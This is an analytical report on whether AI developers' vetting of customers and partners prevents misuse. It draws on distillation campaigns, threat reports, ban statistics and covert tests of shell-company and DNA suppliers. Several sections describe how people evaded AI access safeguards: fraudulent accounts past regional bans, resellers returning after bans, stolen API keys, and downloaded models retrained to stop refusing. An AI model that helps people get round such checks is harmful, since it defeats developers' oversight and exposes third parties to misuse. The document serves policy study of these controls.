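Suppose 1,000 companies apply for access to a model, 20 of them intend to misuse it, and the developer refuses 15 of those 20. If 12 of the 15 then get a similar model from a rival, vetting has kept only three of them away from the technology. The developer can count its refusals, but it doesn't know which of the refused companies would have done harm or where they went next. It also doesn't know how many dishonest companies read its terms and never applied.

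Developers rarely report turning companies away. They announce bans, but a ban after misuse shows only that the developer detected the misuse, perhaps after most of the harm was done. The ban prevents further harm only if the customer can't come back or go elsewhere.

Some kinds of evidence get closer to an answer than others. This table ranks them from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | Example |
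|---|---|---|
| Covert test with risky and ordinary customers assigned at random | How often a check stops an applicant, and whether it responds to risk | Emails to firms that set up companies |
| Covert test without a comparison group | Whether a check lets a known bad request through | Orders for dangerous DNA; PIRG's toy bear |
| Misuse before and after a new check | Whether misuse fell, though other things may have changed too | Anthropic's distillation figures, very roughly |
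| Detailed account of one case | How a check failed or held, but not how often | Developers' threat reports |
| Total number of bans | How much a developer enforces its rules | Anthropic's half-yearly counts |

### Distillation through fake accounts

Three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). They wanted to train their own models on Claude's replies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

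Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so its checks at entry failed to stop these campaigns. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which wouldn't be unusual for a small business. Anthropic found the campaigns partly by looking for patterns across many accounts, which a check on a single applicant can't reveal. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

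Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But Anthropic says it followed the campaign through to the model's launch, so early detection evidently didn't stop the campaign.

Anthropic then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, gave much larger numbers for distillation. A fall would have been some evidence that vetting works.

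| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These figures don't prove that the tighter checks were useless. Anthropic may have got better at finding campaigns, it had tightened only some of the routes, and the total might have been higher without the checks. But they clearly didn't solve the problem. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

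Anthropic competes with these companies and argues publicly for export controls on China, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious. It says it is highly confident about who ran each campaign and that other companies corroborated some of the February findings, but it hasn't published the underlying records. Its evidence that many fake accounts got past sign-up is stronger than its evidence about who was behind them, because a developer can recognise a fake account without knowing who controls it.

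### Other cases in developers' threat reports

Anthropic's September report also covers fraud, spying and other misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so nobody can calculate from them how often vetting fails. But some involve companies much like the partners a developer has to vet.

A China-based studio built more than 20 dating apps on Claude and advertised them as fully human, but about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 personas talking to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic's regional ban had failed to keep the studio out, and Anthropic closed the studio's accounts only after the apps had deceived those people.

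Monitoring the traffic was a weak defence here because the studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app. The studio deceived its users through what it told them outside the conversation. A developer might have noticed this by comparing the app's advertising with the studio's instructions. But the studio had also designed the apps to mislead Apple's and Google's reviewers, so reviewing the finished product isn't a sure defence either.

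In another case, Anthropic's content filter blocked a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't sell its models. Anthropic's customer checks had failed to keep the platform out. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and some of the scientists kept reaching Claude through partners whose data Anthropic doesn't retain.

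Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A developer that assumed every researcher it blocked would have caused a disaster would therefore greatly overstate what its vetting prevented.

Some attackers didn't need accounts of their own. A French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month, using only keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. Extortionists linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters used another stolen key for about three weeks. Checking the customers' identities wouldn't have prevented these attacks, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it had examined how those customers protected their keys.

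### OpenAI's Russian and Iranian cases

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two propaganda campaigns. The operators of the Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators got access even though OpenAI doesn't allow it from Russia. They used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials.

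The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found that about a dozen outlets, some with large audiences, had published or republished nearly 100 articles under the journalists' names between July 2025 and October 2026.

In both cases, OpenAI acted after the material was public. How much the bans prevented depends on what the operators did next, which OpenAI couldn't yet know. The operators also used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors on their progress, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Those reports helped OpenAI investigate the campaigns' effects, which it couldn't have done if it had refused the accounts at the start. Developers therefore learn more from the propagandists they fail to keep out than from those they refuse, though this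 doesn't justify admitting them.

An earlier Russian operation shows that a ban may not last. OpenAI first reported on the operation, which it calls Stop News, in October 2024. A year later, OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) described another set of banned accounts from the operation. The operators were also trying to use other companies' AI tools to make videos.

These campaigns are only indirect evidence about partners, because the campaigns' operators used ChatGPT directly and didn't build products on OpenAI's models. A partner might have more to lose from a ban, such as its customers and the money it spent on development.

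### What ban counts leave out

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) states that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The table compares this number with Anthropic's figures for late 2025, with the 2025 edition of *System Trust and Reporting* and with *Platform Security* (2025).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
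| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Anthropic's bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, which could reflect more misuse, better detection or more fake accounts per offender. Banning one reseller's network of 20,000 accounts, for example, would add 20,000 to the total but stop only one business. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from about 3% to 11%, so at least some of the bans prevented no misuse.

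The published ban counts don't separate partners from people using Claude at home, or violent threats from logins from an unsupported country. They also leave out applicants who were refused an account. The number of bans could rise because a developer's entry checks got worse or because its monitoring got better.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It found no correlation between how dangerous a user was and whether they used a chat window, a coding tool or the interface for businesses. A developer that checks business customers closely and everyone else lightly may therefore be checking some of the most dangerous users only lightly. But the study covers only users whom Anthropic caught and knew enough about to classify.

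### Has restricted access kept anyone out?

The best evidence for vetting comes from models that developers give only to selected organisations. In its September report, Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, although seven Chinese companies had distilled its generally available models. It also said it had found no malicious cyber activity on the Mythos models.

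One Russian-speaking criminal tried to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released. The attacker targeted about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to get access to the model. Every attempt to reach the model failed, although the attacker did steal keys from an AI vendor for models on general sale. In this rare case, the developer knows what a barred person wanted and that they didn't get it, at least by the routes Anthropic observed.

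It's harder to tell how much vetting contributed. A restricted model has few customers, so there are fewer accounts to steal and unusual activity is easier to see. A developer could get some of those benefits even if it chose those customers at random. Anthropic can also report only what it noticed, and Bloomberg revealed the April case in which outsiders used Mythos Preview through a contractor.

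Filters may also explain some successes. Zhipu tried to distil the cyber skills of Fable 5, which anyone can buy, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic had protected Fable without identifying any customers. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

### When outsiders find the problem first

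In August 2025, the Guardian and two other news organisations reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store and process huge numbers of intercepted phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services, including cloud storage and AI services, on September 25, according to Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025).

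Microsoft knew that its customer was the Israeli defence ministry, so a better identity check wouldn't have helped. Its standard terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians. The public accounts don't show that Microsoft had checked what the unit was storing. Microsoft acted about seven weeks after the press reports.

Microsoft's president, Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company doesn't read customers' content in this kind of investigation. It examined its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft could therefore have found some warning signs earlier without looking at customer data. But Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft couldn't get without breaking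 its privacy commitments.

Microsoft's withdrawal of access may not have prevented much surveillance. The unit appears to have moved the calls out of the country within days of the first article, weeks before Microsoft cut off access, according to the Guardian report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move them to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the Guardian.

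Outsiders also found the faults in FoloToy's bear and the gaps in Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips. These cases show that a developer can miss serious misuse by a customer it has correctly identified. They don't establish that outsiders usually notice first, because a problem that a developer fixes quietly never becomes news.

### Testing the firms that sell shell companies

A shell company has no real business of its own. Shell companies are legal, but criminals can use them to hide who owns money or who is buying something. They are also a problem for AI developers. Anthropic says MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax to run a service reselling American models.

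International rules require the firms that set up shell companies to find out who the real owner is. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes an experiment that tested whether the firms do so. The researchers posed as consultants from various countries and emailed firms to ask how to set up a company and what identity documents they would need. The firms didn't know they were in a study. Some of the invented customers were ordinary, while others resembled money launderers, corrupt officials or terrorist financiers, according to the *Global Shell Games* working paper.

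The researchers chose at random which kind of customer wrote to each firm, so if firms had treated the suspicious customers more strictly, the reason would almost certainly have been the kind of customer and not differences between the firms.

The first round, in 2010 and 2011, involved 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 firms. The researchers wrote to each firm twice, at least three months apart. They ran a second round of about 5,400 approaches a decade later. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares the results.

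| Firm's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Didn't reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for an authenticated identity document | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for a document but not an authenticated one | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company without any identity document | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the first round, 22% of the firms that replied asked for no identification, and a customer would have had to approach 11 firms on average to get an untraceable company. In the second round, the average was 10. That change is too small to mean much, particularly because the two rounds used different pools of firms, but a decade of new rules doesn't seem to have made untraceable companies harder to get.

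One firm's refusal does little to stop a customer who can try others. If each approach has a 10% chance of producing an offer and the results are independent, a customer who makes ten approaches has about a 65% chance of getting at least one offer (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Far fewer companies develop leading AI models, so they should find it easier to agree on a common standard. But an applicant refused by all of them can still download an open model.

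The firms also paid little attention to how risky the customer seemed, and a companion experiment found the same of banks asked to open accounts for shell companies. This is the most important result for AI developers, because a firm may ask every customer for a passport and still not react to a very suspicious request. OpenAI's ordinary organisation verification, which doesn't cover an applicant's purpose, might have the same weakness.

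Firms in rich countries did worse at identifying customers than firms in tax havens. Customers had to try about 10 times to find an untraceable company in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and more than 25 times in offshore financial centres. American firms seldom answered, but more than 40% of those that did were willing to skip identification. Allred, Findley and colleagues found in *Anonymous shell companies* (2017) that firms in tax havens also responded to emails that mentioned international law.

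One explanation is that rich countries had spent years pressing tax havens to tighten their rules. Findley and colleagues found that firms tended to be more careful in places with stricter rules on paper, although the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation. Outside pressure may therefore improve screening. AI developers face little such pressure, since no general law requires them to vet partners.

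The experiment has limits. Many firms may have ignored the emails because they never serve foreigners, so the researchers couldn't tell how many were being careful. The researchers also asked for offers without buying companies, so some firms might have asked for documents later. Unlike a firm that has sold a company and may never hear from its owner again, an AI developer can often watch what an approved partner does.

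### Testing the companies that make DNA

Biologists can order pieces of synthetic DNA by post. Many suppliers check whether the customer is suitable and whether the order matches a known toxin or dangerous germ, according to an article from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered genetic material for the virus that caused the 1918 flu pandemic from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped it. Together, the shipments contained everything needed to recreate the virus.

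Kevin Esvelt writes in *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* that his lab found them surprisingly easy to buy, even from companies that check orders. One weakness was that suppliers couldn't see what their competitors were shipping. AI developers have the same problem when a banned customer moves to a rival. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other developers and cloud providers, but it hasn't published how often this leads another company to refuse a customer.

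The DNA test is weaker evidence than the shell-company experiment, though its result was more dramatic. It didn't compare suspicious customers with ordinary ones, and a supplier could have failed to stop the order because it misjudged the customer, the DNA or both. It is still strong evidence that a screening process may not work even if most of an industry uses it.

### How much criminal money do banks stop?

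Banks have run know-your-customer (KYC) checks for decades, so banking should offer the best evidence on whether such checks work. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money that passed through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%.

The 0.2% figure is not a reliable measure of what KYC prevents. It depends on an estimate of the total amount of criminal money, which is very uncertain. It also leaves out any criminals who couldn't open an account or who gave up because laundering the money was too difficult. But police may have found some of the seized money without a bank's help, in which case even 0.2% overstates what bank checks contributed.

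David Lewis, then executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards, was also pessimistic. Findley and colleagues report that he said "everyone is doing badly". He complained that banks' checks too often become a "tick-box process". He was judging how well banks apply the rules, not estimating how much crime the rules prevent. The largest Scandinavian banks, which are among the most strictly regulated, took part in huge money-laundering schemes for years.

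Britain's company register is an extreme example of collecting information without checking it. When Findley and colleagues wrote, owners had to state their identity but not prove it, and one entry listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". An AI developer that accepts whatever applicants type into a form has similarly unreliable records of its partners.

### Which failures does the evidence cover?

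Most of the evidence concerns people who lie about who they are or what they want. The distillation campaigns and both covert tests suggest that light checks at sign-up stop few of the determined ones. There is much less evidence about closer vetting, such as OpenAI's for Daybreak. It could work considerably better, since an applicant has to maintain a false story through more questions, but OpenAI hasn't published how many dishonest applicants it has caught. The Microsoft case suggests that even when developers are certain of a customer's identity, they need to do further checks on its purpose.

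There is almost no evidence on whether vetting stops honest companies with poor safeguards. Threat reports don't cover these companies because the investigators are looking for malice. PIRG's sign-up test found that most developers asked nothing about the product, so it couldn't show what would happen if they asked and acted on the answers. OpenAI reviewed products for more than two years but never published how many dangerous ones it improved or rejected, so it is unclear whether its reviews prevented any products like the Kumma bear.

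The evidence on stolen access supports checking a partner's security more than its identity, because the stolen keys belonged to real customers and the Mythos leak came through a real contractor. The attempts to reach an unreleased model failed, which is encouraging, but the failures can't show which precaution stopped them. The resellers returned quickly after bans, which suggests that closing accounts one by one does little to stop unauthorised resale.

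### What developers would have to publish

Developers already hold much of the missing information.

| Figure | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Applications and refusals at each level of access, with reasons | How many applicants each check stops |
| Confirmed misuse per 1,000 partners, separating lies, poor safeguards and stolen access | Which failures get past vetting |
| Time and traffic between approval and a ban | How much harm happens before detection |
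| Share of banned partners found to have returned, and how soon | Whether bans last |
| Products changed or rejected after a review | Whether checks on competence catch dangerous products |

Comparing closely vetted partners with lightly vetted ones would be misleading, because developers vet the riskiest applicants most closely. A fairer test would be to choose at random which ordinary applicants get a closer check, monitor both groups equally, and compare their later misuse.

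Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose one partner in 1,000 misuses a model and the closer check halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 47,000 partners in each group. A developer with a very large platform could run a trial that size for ordinary access, but a restricted programme with a few hundred members couldn't.

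For restricted programmes, covert tests are more practical. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a plan by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium to send DNA suppliers test orders from invented customers, through the suppliers' usual channels, and report the results anonymously. An AI developer could invite outsiders to do the same with invented companies. The outsiders should report the results themselves, because a company's own test reports can be unreliable, as Takata's customers learned. Even if a developer rejected all of 50 varied applications, its true failure rate for applicants of that kind could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of three.

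## What does vetting cost, and whom does it wrongly exclude?

When dishonest companies are rare, even a fairly accurate check will flag more honest companies than dishonest ones. If a developer wrongly refuses a company, that company may have to rebuild its product on another model or give it up. A company that loses access after launch may also let down its own customers.

### Why most flagged applicants are honest

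Suppose 100,000 companies apply for access to a model, and 100 of them intend to misuse it. A check catches 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,900. It therefore flags 80 dishonest applicants and 1,998 honest ones, and the dishonest share of the flagged group is:

80 ÷ (80 + 1,998) = about 4%

A developer that refused everyone it flagged would turn away 25 honest companies for each dishonest one. That might be justified to keep a weapons programme away from a model, but it's much harder to justify for stopping spam.

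The developer can instead give the flagged applicants a second, closer check, perhaps by phoning them and asking for evidence of their product. Suppose this check catches 90% of the dishonest applicants who reach it and rejects 5% of the honest ones.

| Stage | Dishonest | Honest | Dishonest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first check | 80 | 1,998 | 4% |
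| Refused after the second check | 72 | 100 | 42% |

If each interview takes a reviewer three hours, interviewing the 2,078 flagged applicants would keep three or four people busy for a year. Interviewing all 100,000 applicants would keep more than 160 people busy for a year.

The second check wrongly clears eight more dishonest applicants, but it also clears 1,898 honest ones, or about 237 for each dishonest one. It can't catch the 20 dishonest applicants the first check missed, so 28 of the original 100 still get access.

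This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If the first check flags a company for having no website and the interviewer also distrusts companies without websites, many honest applicants will fail both checks. If half of the 1,998 failed both, the developer would refuse 999 honest companies, and only about 7% of its refusals would be correct.

The result also depends on how common dishonest applicants are. If one applicant in 100 were dishonest instead of one in 1,000, about 29% of those flagged by the first check would be dishonest. A flagged applicant may therefore be more likely to be dishonest in a programme for restricted cyber models, if such programmes attract more attackers. Developers haven't published the error rates of their checks, so all these percentages are illustrative.

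### How often do developers correct their mistakes?

A document check can serve as a second check on users who have already been flagged. According to the news report *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026), Anthropic says it may ask users it has flagged for possible fraud to prove their identity, so that they can appeal instead of being banned outright.

The 42,000 appeals that Anthropic upheld in the first half of 2026 are probably close to a minimum for its mistaken bans, since some people with a good case won't have appealed. If all its bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, it would have made about 1.2 million mistakes. That figure is almost certainly too high, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to contest each ban.

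An appeal helps only if the developer is willing to reconsider. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes OpenAI's support staff as saying that they can't review a final decision again, even if OpenAI made it before fixing a broader problem. This is one user's account, but such a rule would leave people shut out by an error the company had already found.

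A mistaken ban does more damage when the customer is a company. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a programmers' blogging site, cites reports of a whole organisation losing access to Claude at once. The post is a weak source, but the risk is plausible because a product that thousands of people use may depend on one account.

### Holders of Russian passports

In October 2026 users of Claude complained on Reddit, X and Telegram that Anthropic had blocked their accounts as soon as they uploaded a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes several cases. One man said he was living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He used a paid account for work, and Anthropic had charged him for it two days before blocking him. Users in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories,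 and another user said his appeal had failed.

The cause is unconfirmed. Anthropic's published rules don't mention citizenship, and the company hadn't commented on the complaints when Meduza reported them. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) found no independently verified evidence that nationality alone was responsible. The user in Georgia published a letter in which Anthropic's security team blamed a "large number of signals" on his account without naming them. Some users with Chinese passports passed the check, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China either. Russians who passed would have had little reason to post about it, so the complaints don't show how many failed.

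Anthropic's regional rule is one possible explanation. It bars people and companies in unsupported countries, such as Russia, as well as those companies' employees anywhere in the world, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). A Russian programmer living in Georgia would break the rule by working remotely for a Moscow firm, but not by working for a Georgian one. A passport doesn't show where its holder lives or works, so it can't distinguish these cases. If Anthropic does treat a Russian passport as a strong warning sign, it will wrongly exclude many people who left Russia.

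### Foreign and small companies

Anthropic also knowingly excludes honest companies through its regional rule. A Russian firm that makes hospital software can't get access however good its safeguards are, and neither can a firm elsewhere that Russian owners control. Anthropic accepts this because it can't easily tell which of these firms might pass the model to their government.

Small companies are more likely to fail on paperwork. To verify an organisation, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for its legal name, address and business registration number. Two people testing an idea before forming a company may not have a registration number. A month's delay is also harder for a start-up, which may have only a few months' money left, than for a bank with one project on hold. Developers haven't published their refusals by country or company size, so it's unclear how many such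 firms they turn away.

### Safety researchers

People who test a model's safeguards act much like attackers, since both try to make the model break its rules. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, note that developers find it hard to tell the two apart. They cite evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after researchers tested whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted works.

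Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside researchers who test their models. Some developers' terms prohibited such tests altogether. The paper proposed a "safe harbor", under which a developer would promise not to punish people who test its models in good faith. In 2024, more than 350 researchers and campaigners signed an open letter asking for a safe harbor.

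Developers can also bias the selection of researchers without suspending anyone. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers controlled who entered their research programmes, which let them favour projects that matched their own priorities or threatened their business less. They recommended faster appeals for researchers and an independently run access programme.

These findings date from 2024 and early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have since opened programmes for security professionals, but these are for cybersecurity, so a consumer group checking whether a toy bear will talk to children about knives wouldn't obviously qualify.

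Developers have shown that they can allow such tests. For a public event at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI provided access under which participants wouldn't be banned for inappropriate requests. The organisers guarded against abuse by having participants work on secure laptops.

Excluding researchers also makes vetting worse, because outsiders find problem partners that the developer has missed. PIRG found one by testing the Kumma teddy bear, but strict monitoring might have flagged PIRG's testers as well as the toy.

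### The cost to privacy

Identity checks require honest people to hand over documents that a thief could use. In Anthropic's process, a user photographs a passport or similar document and may also have to take a live selfie. A face is almost impossible to change after a leak, unlike a password. Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* reports that Illinois law treats such face scans as biometric information, which has special legal protection.

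Critics also pointed to an earlier reported exposure of identity images, in another context, that involved Persona, the company Anthropic uses for verification. Some feared that the company would keep their data and use it for something else, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Others objected that they could no longer use a chatbot under a false name. Someone asking about an illness or an abusive employer might reasonably not want a passport linked to the conversation.

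Anthropic addresses some of these concerns. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal, but doesn't copy them to its own systems. It says it won't train models on them or share them for marketing. But it will hand over data when a valid legal process requires it, so these promises are of limited comfort to someone who fears a government.

To verify a company, an employee has to submit a personal document and may have to take a selfie. This burden is odd because the employer gets to use the model, but the employee suffers most of the harm if the data leaks.

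The two-stage calculation suggests that the developer could reduce this burden by asking only the 2,078 flagged applicants for documents, which would spare nearly 98,000 others. But Anthropic's checks also cover certain capabilities and routine reviews. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* noted that when the checks began, Anthropic hadn't specified which uses would trigger one. Users therefore couldn't know in advance whether they would have to identify themselves.

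### When the partner is a competitor

A developer may refuse a partner because the two companies compete. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most direct access to its models from Windsurf, which makes an AI tool for programmers. Windsurf said it had less than a week's notice, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Windsurf could still get some capacity through other providers, but not enough for its customers. It told users to bring their own Anthropic API keys and offered them a discount on Google's Gemini.

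Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after news leaked that OpenAI planned to buy the company for a reported $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the planned sale was the main reason and said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for capacity.

Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent at the time. OpenAI's purchase then collapsed, and in July another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf. Cognition announced that Windsurf would have full access to the latest Claude models, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Anthropic soon restored Windsurf's direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, according to TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application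 war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025). The timing fits Kaplan's explanation that Anthropic's main concern was who would own Windsurf.

Anthropic didn't present cutting Windsurf's access to Claude as a safety decision, and companies don't usually have to supply their rivals. It also had a legitimate worry that OpenAI might learn from Claude's replies. But Windsurf already competed with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. A developer that competes with a successful partner could easily find a safety reason to drop it, and the partner would struggle to prove the real motive.

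Closer vetting makes this problem worse, because the developer asks partners what they plan to build. In 2020, OpenAI required applicants to send a video of their product before launch. A start-up might hesitate to send one to a company that could release a similar product a few months later.

### Fragmentation, exclusion and capture

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts and giving them different levels of access. Her broader criticism is that companies and governments make these decisions separately, often by rules that outsiders can't see.

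Hurel expects fragmentation, because each developer has its own tiers and applicants can't tell what standard they must meet or how to challenge a refusal. She also expects exclusion, mainly of people outside the United States. The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's newest models showed allied countries that they could lose a model overnight, and she thinks this will push them towards building their own models or using Chinese ones.

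The third is capture, by which she means that governments can shape what a developer sells and to whom. Without a common standard, each company negotiates with Washington alone. A company may also want to please officials, because trusted-partner status can help it win contracts.

The shutdown is good evidence for her concern about exclusion, though a government, not Anthropic's vetting, caused it. The evidence for capture is more mixed. Anthropic sued the US government in an earlier dispute but complied with the June order immediately.

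Hurel wants developers and governments to agree on published criteria for trusted status, starting with a basic set now and adding formal standards later. Published criteria would help honest applicants prepare and make it harder for developers to disguise refusals made for commercial reasons. Dishonest applicants could also use the criteria to prepare, so developers would need to keep some of their warning signs secret.

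If developers share decisions as well as criteria, an honest company that is wrongly refused once could be shut out everywhere. If five developers each wrongly refused 2% of honest applicants, and their mistakes were unrelated, almost every honest company could still find a supplier. If all five used one list with the same error rate, 2% of honest applicants would have none. However, separate decisions also let some dishonest companies shop around until a developer accepts them.

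### Can a refused company just download a model?

Some critics think refusals are futile because anyone can download a model that is nearly as good. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models have closed the gap with the best restricted ones.

The gap between the best downloadable models and the best closed ones is small. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that it had averaged four months since January. Estimates for cybersecurity are somewhat longer. Epoch AI put that gap at six to seven months in October. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had earlier put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the cybersecurity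 gap has widened again.

Downloadable models may also have weaker safeguards. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Even if a model does refuse, anyone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing.

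Many ordinary companies already use such models. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China found that Chinese models are widespread in American business and that much of their use is hard to track. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, which help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither has a contract with a Chinese developer or has paid one, according to the Indian news agency IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

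This shows that a refused company has alternatives, but it doesn't show that vetting caused anyone to switch. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes the trend to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to the best. Switching can also be slow, and Windsurf had less than a week to do it. DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, and a company that had built an American model into its product as deeply might need as long.

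One reply to the futility argument is that even a short delay is useful. If attackers must wait six months for a downloadable model as good as a restricted one, defenders can spend those months using the restricted model to find and repair flaws. AISI warned that the narrowing gap between downloadable and restricted models leaves defenders less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

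The delay helps only if repairs reach users quickly. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 per attack. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users.

The other reply is that misuse of a hosted model leaves records. The developer has the user's account, payment details and often their requests, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic traced the campaigns in their threat reports. The developer has no such records when somebody runs a downloaded model. That person may have to rent computers from a cloud provider that knows who they are, but they can avoid this if the model runs on a home computer. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip caught up with the best models within a year.

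Traceability is partly a reason to admit applicants a developer might otherwise refuse. If a developer turns away a suspicious marketing agency, the agency can download GLM and work unmonitored. If the developer instead gives the agency access to an ordinary model with the usual safeguards, the developer can monitor the traffic and close the account. This reasoning applies only when the developer's model adds little to what the agency could download anyway, so it's a poor reason to give a doubtful applicant access to a restricted cyber model.

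Refusing a careless toymaker could even leave children worse off. The toymaker isn't trying to hurt anyone and would probably accept help with its filters. If it switches to a downloaded model with few safeguards, the developer that refused it can no longer test the toy, correct the model or cut off the toymaker's access.

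## How should a developer vet a partner, step by step?

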